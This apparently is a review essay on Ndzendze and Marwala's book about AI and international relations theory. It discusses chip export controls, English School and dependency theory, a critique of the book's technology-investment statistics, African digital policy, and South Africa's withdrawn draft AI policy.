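### Bans, embargoes and international society

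Governments have been doing something closer to the reverse. Chapter 5 mentions American and Indian restrictions on Chinese apps and devices, and chapter 6 describes President Trump's 2019 order cutting off exports of American technology to Huawei. The authors find this paradoxical, because a democracy that shuts out foreign AI to protect liberal values becomes less liberal by taking choices away from its own citizens. Democracies have imposed embargoes and tariffs before, but usually during wars, slumps or Cold War disputes.

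The paradox is real but smaller than they suggest. They write of citizens' "enshrined rights" to buy technologies, but few liberals would consider access to a foreign app as important as free speech or a fair trial. An app through which people speak to each other is a harder case, because banning it restricts expression as well as purchases. Freedom House lowered the United States' score by 3 points for 2025, but it cited paralysis in Congress, executive power, pressure on free expression and weaker safeguards against corruption, and did not mention bans on technology. The paradox also applies more to import bans than to export controls, which mainly limit what foreigners can obtain.

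The chapter ends with the question of what a "full-fledged AI embargo" would look like and whether it is possible, given how closely data systems are connected. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is a partial answer. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them, as The Business Times explained that month in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

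In Chapter 8, the authors divide machine learning into five stages: collecting data, storing it, preparing it, training an algorithm and building applications. They locate the dispute between the United States and China at the two ends, in fears about Chinese access to American data and in bans on products. The chip rule is new because it targets training, which falls between these ends and uses physical equipment that a government can count and license. The rule is still far from a full embargo, since it requires a licence rather than forbidding all supply, and it does not stop ideas or published software from crossing borders. Interconnection has been less of an obstacle than the authors feared, because governments can enforce rules at the data centres that connect everyone.

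Ndzendze and Marwala use the English School to explain who excludes whom. Hedley Bull, one of its founders, distinguished an international system, in which states only have to take account of each other, from an international society, in which they also accept common rules and institutions. He added world society, whose members are individual people. After the Opium Wars, Western powers imposed unequal treaties on China, judging that it did not meet their "standard of civilisation". China had applied its own standards to its neighbours, treating them as tributaries. Ndzendze and Marwala think similar "AI communities" are forming, with the United States and its allies in one and China and Russia, which are less closely joined, in the other.

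Unlike a purely economic account, this one explains why governments refuse profitable trade. It also fits the European Union's treatment of the American firms Google, Apple, Amazon and Facebook, which it has investigated and fined but not tried to drive out. One would expect such restraint in a dispute within a society that has shared rules.

Other facts in the book fit realism better. Chapter 6 describes American efforts at "coercing" the country's closest allies to shun Chinese equipment, which they would have done of their own accord if common identity had produced the exclusion. The timing is also hard to explain with the English School. The United States and China began technical cooperation some forty years before the trade war, when their political systems were at least as far apart as in 2019 but China was weaker. Perhaps a difference in identity leads a government to see a possible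 threat, and a shift in power leads it to act. This explanation would use two theories in sequence, one of the combinations listed in chapter 2.

### Diplomacy with companies and machines

The English School treats diplomacy as an institution of international society, meaning a long-standing practice more basic than an organisation such as the United Nations. Diplomacy traditionally took place between states, but Ndzendze and Marwala point out that Denmark and the United Kingdom have sent envoys to Silicon Valley to deal with technology companies. They conclude that diplomacy now includes representation to firms. In chapter 8 they describe such companies as the School's major challenge, because the firms can move between societies and play governments off against one another.

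A government can send an envoy to a company without making it a state. Governments have long sent officials to bargain with businesses, and a small country may just need someone who can get a meeting at Google. It would be a bigger change if companies gained rights that governments had to respect, or if their promises bound them as treaties bind states. The authors came close to this question in a January 2021 article for the South African comment site Thought Leader, where they proposed a new social contract between citizens, states and the companies that produce AI. They also mentioned a "Digital Geneva Convention" under which firms pledged not to let their technology be used against civilians, but doubted that the pledge would survive pressure from governments that wanted the technology for military operations.

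Chapter 6 lists three possible uses of AI in foreign ministries: modelling complicated negotiations, checking whether states keep their commitments, and forecasting the other side's positions and tactics. The authors thought such uses were still to come, since algorithms were not necessarily better at prediction than people. Their view is out of date for forecasting. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) describes a statistical tie between the ten best bots and ten professional forecasters.

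A negotiator needs to know the least that the other side would accept, which is harder to forecast than public events because the other side is trying to conceal it. The same problem limits Ndzendze's claim that AI will make wars caused by bluffing rare, because a bluff is often about resolve rather than strength. A government may know exactly how many missiles its rival has and still not know whether the rival would use them over a small island.

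Chapter 9 of the book traces the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 to the Ems telegram, and claims that a badly translated phrase in it offended France. On that reading, better machine translation might have helped. But Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister, had shortened the text before releasing it so that the king's reply sounded like a snub, and an accurate translation would still have conveyed the insult. AI can remove honest misunderstandings between governments, but it also gives leaders better tools for altering messages to provoke a rival.

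Ndzendze's own commentary adds little on diplomacy itself. The articles he wrote alone for Thought Leader in early 2021 include one on South Africa's armed forces and one on its trade with the United States. In the second, he observed that business had stayed robust under President Trump despite mutual mistrust. This slightly supports the liberal view, since it suggests that commerce can survive poor political relations.

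The book is not quite consistent on who makes the rules for AI. In chapter 1 the authors say that companies have tried to frame international regulations, and that liberals will find this agreeable. In chapter 6 they call states the "prime movers". They cite the Pentagon's five 2020 ethical principles for AI in war, which include human responsibility and control, and China's aim of leading the world in AI laws and ethics by 2025. They also mention competition for influence in the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that sets technical standards.

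The chip rule supports chapter 6, at least where governments are willing to use their power. Chip makers and data-centre operators have a strong incentive to sell to Chinese customers, but the US government can still make them apply for a licence. Firms have more freedom where governments have not legislated or where officials lack the knowledge to do so. The authors expect citizens to hold governments to whatever rules they adopt, but the problem from chapter 5 applies here too. If fabricated information prevents voters from judging a war, it will also make it harder for them to judge whether their government is obeying its own AI rules.

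## Africa's place in the theory and politics of AI

Only a few powerful states can cut a rival off from advanced chips, and IR scholars have long built their theories around such states. In chapter 2, Ndzendze and Marwala argue that this habit has left Africa out of the field. They cite the structural realist Waltz, who thought it "ridiculous" to base a theory of international politics on countries outside Eurasia and North America. They side with the political scientist Errol Henderson, who objects that less powerful states make up most of the world's countries and hold most of its people. Henderson adds that scholars rarely test their theories in Africa or revise them in light of African events.

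Waltz can defend starting with the great powers in a theory of the whole international system if those powers set the conditions under which every other state lives. But scholars who claim that trade prevents war, or that rich countries keep poor ones poor, need evidence from all states because their claims apply to all of them.

The authors also consider whether AI distracts the field from its neglect of poor countries and women. They reply that AI is entering a world with these inequalities and will affect poor countries even if they only consume it, so theorists should study it soon. That is a good answer for scholars, who can study AI and inequality together, but a weaker one to a parallel objection the authors mention, that countries short of electricity, factories and basic infrastructure should not rush into the fourth industrial revolution (4IR). AI may affect such a country regardless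 of what the country does, but its government still has to decide whether to pay for data centres or power lines first.

The book uses African cases less than one would expect from this argument. Its index entry for Africa lists no page in the chapters on realism, liberalism, hegemonic stability or the English School, though South Africa has one page in the realist chapter. When the authors write about power and war, they look mostly at the United States, China and Russia, much as Waltz would have advised. African countries appear mainly in chapter 7, as data, and in chapter 9, as examples of language policy. Henderson asked for theories to be changed in light of African cases, but the authors do not do this in either chapter.

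### Technology and investment in twenty countries

Chapter 7 is about dependency theory, which began with scholars such as Raúl Prebisch and Celso Furtado. They blamed Latin America's poverty on inequality within countries and on a division of labour between countries that favoured the rich ones. Ndzendze and Marwala ask whether the Fourth Industrial Revolution will repeat the pattern. If investors prefer countries that already have advanced technology, regardless of poorer countries' efforts to improve, the rich countries will pull further ahead. They call this a "Matthew effect".

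They measure technology with the "technological readiness" score in the World Economic Forum's Global Competitiveness Index, which has a maximum of 7. They measure investment with World Bank figures on foreign direct investment (FDI), meaning investment by a firm in productive assets that it controls in another country. They chose ten countries with the highest scores in 2009 and ten with some of the lowest, followed them until 2017, and tested three propositions:

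- FDI into a country rises when its readiness score rises.
- High and low scorers differ in the FDI they receive.
- Low scorers receive no new FDI even when their scores improve.

In the chapter's introduction, the authors count seven African countries among the ten lowest scorers, but in the methods section they count eight. Eight is correct for the countries they chart: Burundi, Chad, Ethiopia, Lesotho, Mauritania, Rwanda, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. The other two are Bolivia and Nepal. The authors replaced Angola, for which data were patchy, with Rwanda, but this cannot explain the discrepancy because both countries are African. The replacement also biases the sample a little, because they chose Rwanda partly for its recent growth.

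For each country, they calculated the yearly percentage changes in the score and in FDI, and then the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means the two always moved together in proportion, 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means they moved in exactly opposite directions. (The authors mistakenly write that figures near −1 show "a lack of a relationship".) The table gives their results, with each country's rank among the twenty.

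| High scorers | Correlation | Rank | Low scorers | Correlation | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.68 | 1 | Burundi | 0.61 | 2 |
| Luxembourg | 0.45 | 4 | Zimbabwe | 0.61 | 3 |
| Hong Kong | 0.40 | 6 | Mauritania | 0.40 | 5 |
| Netherlands | 0.28 | 8 | Nepal | 0.37 | 7 |
| Switzerland | 0.19 | 9 | Bolivia | 0.05 | 11 |
| Denmark | 0.05 | 10 | Rwanda | −0.04 | 13 |
| Finland | 0.02 | 12 | Lesotho | −0.14 | 14 |
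| Norway | −0.34 | 18 | Chad | −0.20 | 15 |
| United Kingdom | −0.36 | 19 | Ethiopia | −0.30 | 16 |
| Singapore | −0.67 | 20 | Tanzania | −0.33 | 17 |

Nine yearly observations give only eight changes per country, too few to show much. With eight pairs, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.71 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the twenty correlations is that strong. (The p-value printed for Sweden is 0.636, but its correlation implies about 0.064, so the printed figure is probably missing a zero.) Even if technology and investment were unrelated everywhere, one country in twenty would be expected to pass this test by chance. Burundi's correlation of 0.61 is compatible with anything from a slight negative relationship to a nearly perfect positive one. The average correlation is 0.07 for the high scorers and 0.10 for the low scorers.

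Some of the scores also look wrong. Nepal's score rises from 2.5 to 4.2 in 2011 and falls back to 2.63 a year later, and Bolivia, Burundi and Chad have similar jumps in the same year. Burundi scores 2.1 in 2015, 2.96 in 2016 and 2.11 in 2017. Bolivia's score for 2016 is also 2.96, which suggests a copying error. With so few observations, one or two false jumps can determine a country's correlation.

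The data do not measure AI either. The readiness score reflects how easily firms in a country can obtain and use existing technology, especially information and communications technology. The authors say it has taken account of AI "in recent years", but they do not separate AI from the rest of the score. The Forum has a separate score for a country's capacity to innovate, which the authors leave out of their test. A country could therefore raise its readiness score by buying more foreign technology.

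### Dependency or a window of opportunity

The authors also sorted the yearly changes by how the score and FDI moved. FDI grew despite a falling score 20 times among the high scorers and 11 times among the low scorers, which they misread as a sign that investors were more lenient with poor countries. Including years in which the score stood still, FDI grew without any improvement in technology 32 times in the rich group and 29 times in the poor one. It fell 22 and 24 times, respectively. The groups fared about equally, which supports the authors' conclusion that there is no permanent Matthew effect in investment.

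This is weak evidence against dependency theory. One good year for one poor country is enough to refute the third proposition, and dependency theorists never claimed that poor countries receive no investment. Fernando Henrique Cardoso, whom the authors quote, complained of "financial and technological penetration" of poor countries by rich ones. He saw foreign investment as part of how dependency works. Testing his account would require finding out who owns the new factories, where the profits go and whether local workers learn skills they can use elsewhere. The authors touch on these questions when they mention that African governments have required Chinese investors to employ mostly local staff and pass on skills. They also recommend further research on how much FDI poor countries use to catch up in technology.

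The scores are better evidence for the theory than the correlations. Between 2009 and 2017 the average rose from 5.88 to 6.23 among the high scorers but only from 2.50 to 2.55 among the low scorers. All ten rich countries improved, while four of the ten poor ones scored lower than before. If chance had played a large part in the 2009 ranking, countries at both extremes would have tended to move towards the middle. The gap in technology widened even though investors did not avoid the poor countries.

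In Ethiopia, for example, the authors report that FDI grew by 620% over the period, but the country's readiness score rose only from 2.29 to 2.36. Investors evidently came for reasons other than readiness, and their investment did little for the country's access to technology.

The authors nevertheless argue that poor countries can still attract investment and use it to catch up. They warn that these countries' position may become harder to reverse if they do not close the gap quickly, "possibly within the next decade", though nothing in the data supports that deadline. They also expect the periphery to grow and the core to shrink, all else being equal, which would leave little time to catch up.

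More recent evidence suggests that using AI should be distinguished from producing it. Jain (2026), in *The State of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Africa*, writes that the continent is not a major centre for developing the most advanced models, but that adoption is accelerating in farming, health, finance, logistics and public services. He cites African Development Bank predictions that AI will add between $250 billion and $1 trillion to Africa's GDP by 2035. Africa could gain even the higher amount and still be dependent if its firms rented all their models from abroad.

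Arsenault objects that the chapter omits the people who do precarious work training AI systems, the near-monopoly of American technology firms, and the instability that rapid automation could cause. Her first two points concern the division of labour that dependency theorists study. A worker who labels images for a foreign company, for example, contributes to a valuable product but owns no part of it. The omission is odd because Ndzendze and two co-authors had already described African countries, in a 2021 policy brief, as consumers of technology, suppliers of the minerals it needs and contributors to the training of algorithms, "albeit not always consensually".

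### Postcolonial theory and its neighbours

In chapter 9, on postcolonial theory, Ndzendze and Marwala warn that AI could prolong the unequal relationship between former colonies and their old rulers through commerce and the exploitation of data, but most of their discussion is about language. Julius Nyerere made Swahili Tanzania's national language and translated Shakespeare into it. In Ethiopia, Emperor Haile Selassie made Eritrea a province in 1962, ignoring its political, cultural and linguistic independence, and so strengthened the movement to secede. Ndzendze and Marwala conclude that language can hold a state together, and that AI gives African countries new ways to use it. They mention OBTranslate, a Nigerian app with a library of 2,000 African languages, and Reah, which translates South African Sign Language. They also think that people who can describe new technologies in their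 own languages are better placed to invent them.

The argument about invention is plausible, but the authors give no real example. They also don't ask who owns the texts and recordings from which translation programs learn, although their warning about data clearly raises that question. A foreign company could preserve an endangered language and still keep the profits. Domestic governments may be a problem too. The authors describe how a government dominated by French speakers has oppressed Cameroon's English-speaking minority for decades, and they accept that a coherent language policy for the 4IR requires social cohesion and democracy.

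They then turn to two African thinkers on the ethics of AI. The South African law professor Christof Heyns argued from Ubuntu, which the authors call the ethical foundation of many African cultures, that people must supervise decisions about life and death however efficient armed drones become. John Lamola argues that dystopian visions of AI have European roots, and that people elsewhere who uncritically adopt them accept a form of neo-colonialism. The authors present both arguments as contributions of postcolonial theory without noticing the tension between them. Heyns, starting from African premises, feared that algorithms would exercise power anonymously and without having to justify it. Lamola is right that fears about technology have a history, but that history does not show whether they are justified.

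Constructivists distinguish "brute facts", which exist whatever people think, from "social facts" such as anarchy. The authors' main example is the Ems telegram, which shows how a new technology can speed up a quarrel over words. Arsenault complains that their section has little on how people interact with machines, how local history shapes technology, or how technology and society change each other. Her complaint is fair, since the authors do not extend the telegraph example to AI.

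Feminists observe that men have dominated both diplomacy and the study of it, and the authors add that about 90% of executives in American technology companies are men. The authors have no figures for China but infer a similar imbalance because most of its engineers are men. They want researchers to consider gender at every stage, from a system's design to its use. The American figure is only indirect evidence that the companies' products treat women worse.

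Green theorists value nature for its own sake and not just for its use to people. The authors apply this view by asking scholars to distinguish harmful kinds of AI from helpful ones. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, most of which came from non-renewable sources when the authors wrote, but AI can also make farming more precise and help restore damaged environments. The authors do not estimate either effect, so a reader cannot judge which is larger.

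Ndzendze and Marwala conclude the chapter by saying that the critical theories predict "quite accurately" how power works in the age of AI. These theories do predict that the benefits of AI will follow existing inequalities, but the prediction is so broad that little could contradict it. Ndzendze and Marwala also recommend more quantitative work, which would help here, for instance by comparing how well the same program works in English and in Swahili.

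### Search engines, China and a continental strategy

In his policy writing, Ndzendze treats great-power rivalry as a chance for African governments to bargain. After the United States barred Huawei from using Google's Android system on new devices, Ndzendze proposed in *Huawei-Google clash is an opportunity for African search engines* (2020) that Africans build their own search engines and offer them to Huawei. Nearly a third of South African smartphones were made by Huawei, and Google handled about 98% of the country's searches.

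He based his argument on the power of defaults. Google had paid Apple $9 billion in 2017 to be the default search engine on its devices, and Baidu had grown in China by courting thousands of internet cafés. Huawei needed a replacement for Google, and Baidu had struggled outside China. An African search engine would keep data on the continent, where it could support local advertising, research and education. He warned that small developers could not do this without large companies and governments, and that Huawei was already talking to Russia's Yandex and to Indian firms.

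The opening closed later in 2020, when Huawei announced that its own engine, Petal Search, was available in more than 170 countries and regions, including South Africa, according to a notice on the South African site TechCentral. Ndzendze had known that Huawei was testing an engine but thought it compared poorly with Google. He was right that being the default search engine matters, but that also gave Huawei a reason to keep the position for itself. He named no African company that could have built a competitor, and any that succeeded would have depended on Huawei instead of Google.

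In their 2021 brief *What is Africa's Digital Agenda?*, Abimbola, Ndzendze and Aggad reviewed digital policies across the continent and found that nearly every country had some form of digital policy. The common priorities were infrastructure, electronic government, cybersecurity and online trade. Only Egypt had a national AI strategy, published that July. Huawei had built up to 70% of Africa's 4G base stations, and many governments had ignored American pressure and pursued closer digital ties with China. Their response would have been a useful case for the book's chapter on hegemony, which considers how the United States pressed its closest allies.

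The brief also describes how the European Union influences African rules. The EU was giving Africa about €20 billion a year in development aid. It had also put definitions from its data protection law into a new agreement with African, Caribbean and Pacific states. African signatories would have to pass new laws to comply, and only South Africa already had a comparable legal framework. This is stronger evidence of dependency than the investment study, because it shows how a richer partner can set the terms. But citizens may benefit from the protection.

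Abimbola and colleagues recommend that each government draw up its digital agenda with companies and civil society, that the continent harmonise these agendas, and that foreign partners then adapt to them. They argue that countries which separately copy Chinese, European, American or Russian models will end up with incompatible standards. A common approach would make Africa more attractive to investors and prevent governments from undercutting each other on digital taxes. The plan would be hard to enforce, because a government that wants a particular data centre or loan can still accept a foreign partner's terms on its own.

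Infrastructure has remained the priority. The Carnegie Endowment reported in April 2026 that 57% of the African technology policy documents it tracked dealt only with digital infrastructure (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Innovation and skills appeared mostly in combination with other aims. Jili (2025) writes in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* that several governments are also building local data centres to rely less on the United States and Europe, and that Huawei has become a major company in that market. Keeping data at home is part of what Ndzendze wanted in 2020, but whether it brings independence depends on who can maintain and access the equipment.

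Ndzendze is less worried about China than some postcolonial writers are. In a co-written article for the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, he dismissed fears that Mandarin teaching at Confucius Institutes was neo-colonialism. But he does not embrace every alternative to the West. After the 2023 BRICS summit in South Africa, he argued in the same newspaper that the meeting had no effect on stock markets and that much of the excitement about a new financial order was misplaced. The market index he followed fell by 0.65% as the summit opened, though one day's movement is weak evidence of what the group might achieve in finance or technology over a decade.

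### South Africa's withdrawn AI policy

South Africa published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026. News24 then discovered that several academic journals in the draft's references did not exist, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy", according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). Cabinet approved the withdrawal in early June so that his department could rework the policy, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026).

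In his article of 7 June, Ndzendze welcomed a new panel of seven experts and asked it to correct another fault in the draft policy. The draft proposed a national strategy for AI skills that included universities but did not list the department of higher education among the bodies that would carry out the policy. Ndzendze argues that AI disrupts universities by making it harder to know whether students did their own work and by reducing demand for graduates. Both problems cross borders. Two universities with different rules on AI may struggle to run a joint degree, and the authority that validates foreign qualifications cannot easily tell how much of the work was done by AI.

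He proposes a "South African Consensus" on AI in education to succeed the Beijing Consensus, which UNESCO sponsored in May 2019. The Beijing Consensus predates ChatGPT by three and a half years, not by more than four, as he writes. Leaving out the department was a clear oversight, and his request to include it is modest. The international consensus is more ambitious, and he does not say what it would contain or why universities abroad would adopt it. He also has a professional interest in the subject, as the official responsible for his university's global engagement.

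The panel's work has taken longer than the government first promised. Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, reported that Malatsi said in September a new draft would be ready by March. The team had a deadline of 30 November, but the draft is due to go to Cabinet by March 2027, according to van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, writes that the draft will stay unpublished until Cabinet approves it for comment, so nobody outside the process can yet tell whether the panel has taken Ndzendze's advice.

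Members of Parliament have had no better access. Whitehead (2026) reports in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that in November the officials redrafting the policy told the communications committee they had no mandate to brief it, and that MPs are now considering a dedicated AI Act. This secrecy runs against the 2021 brief, which called for companies and civil society to help write national digital policies.
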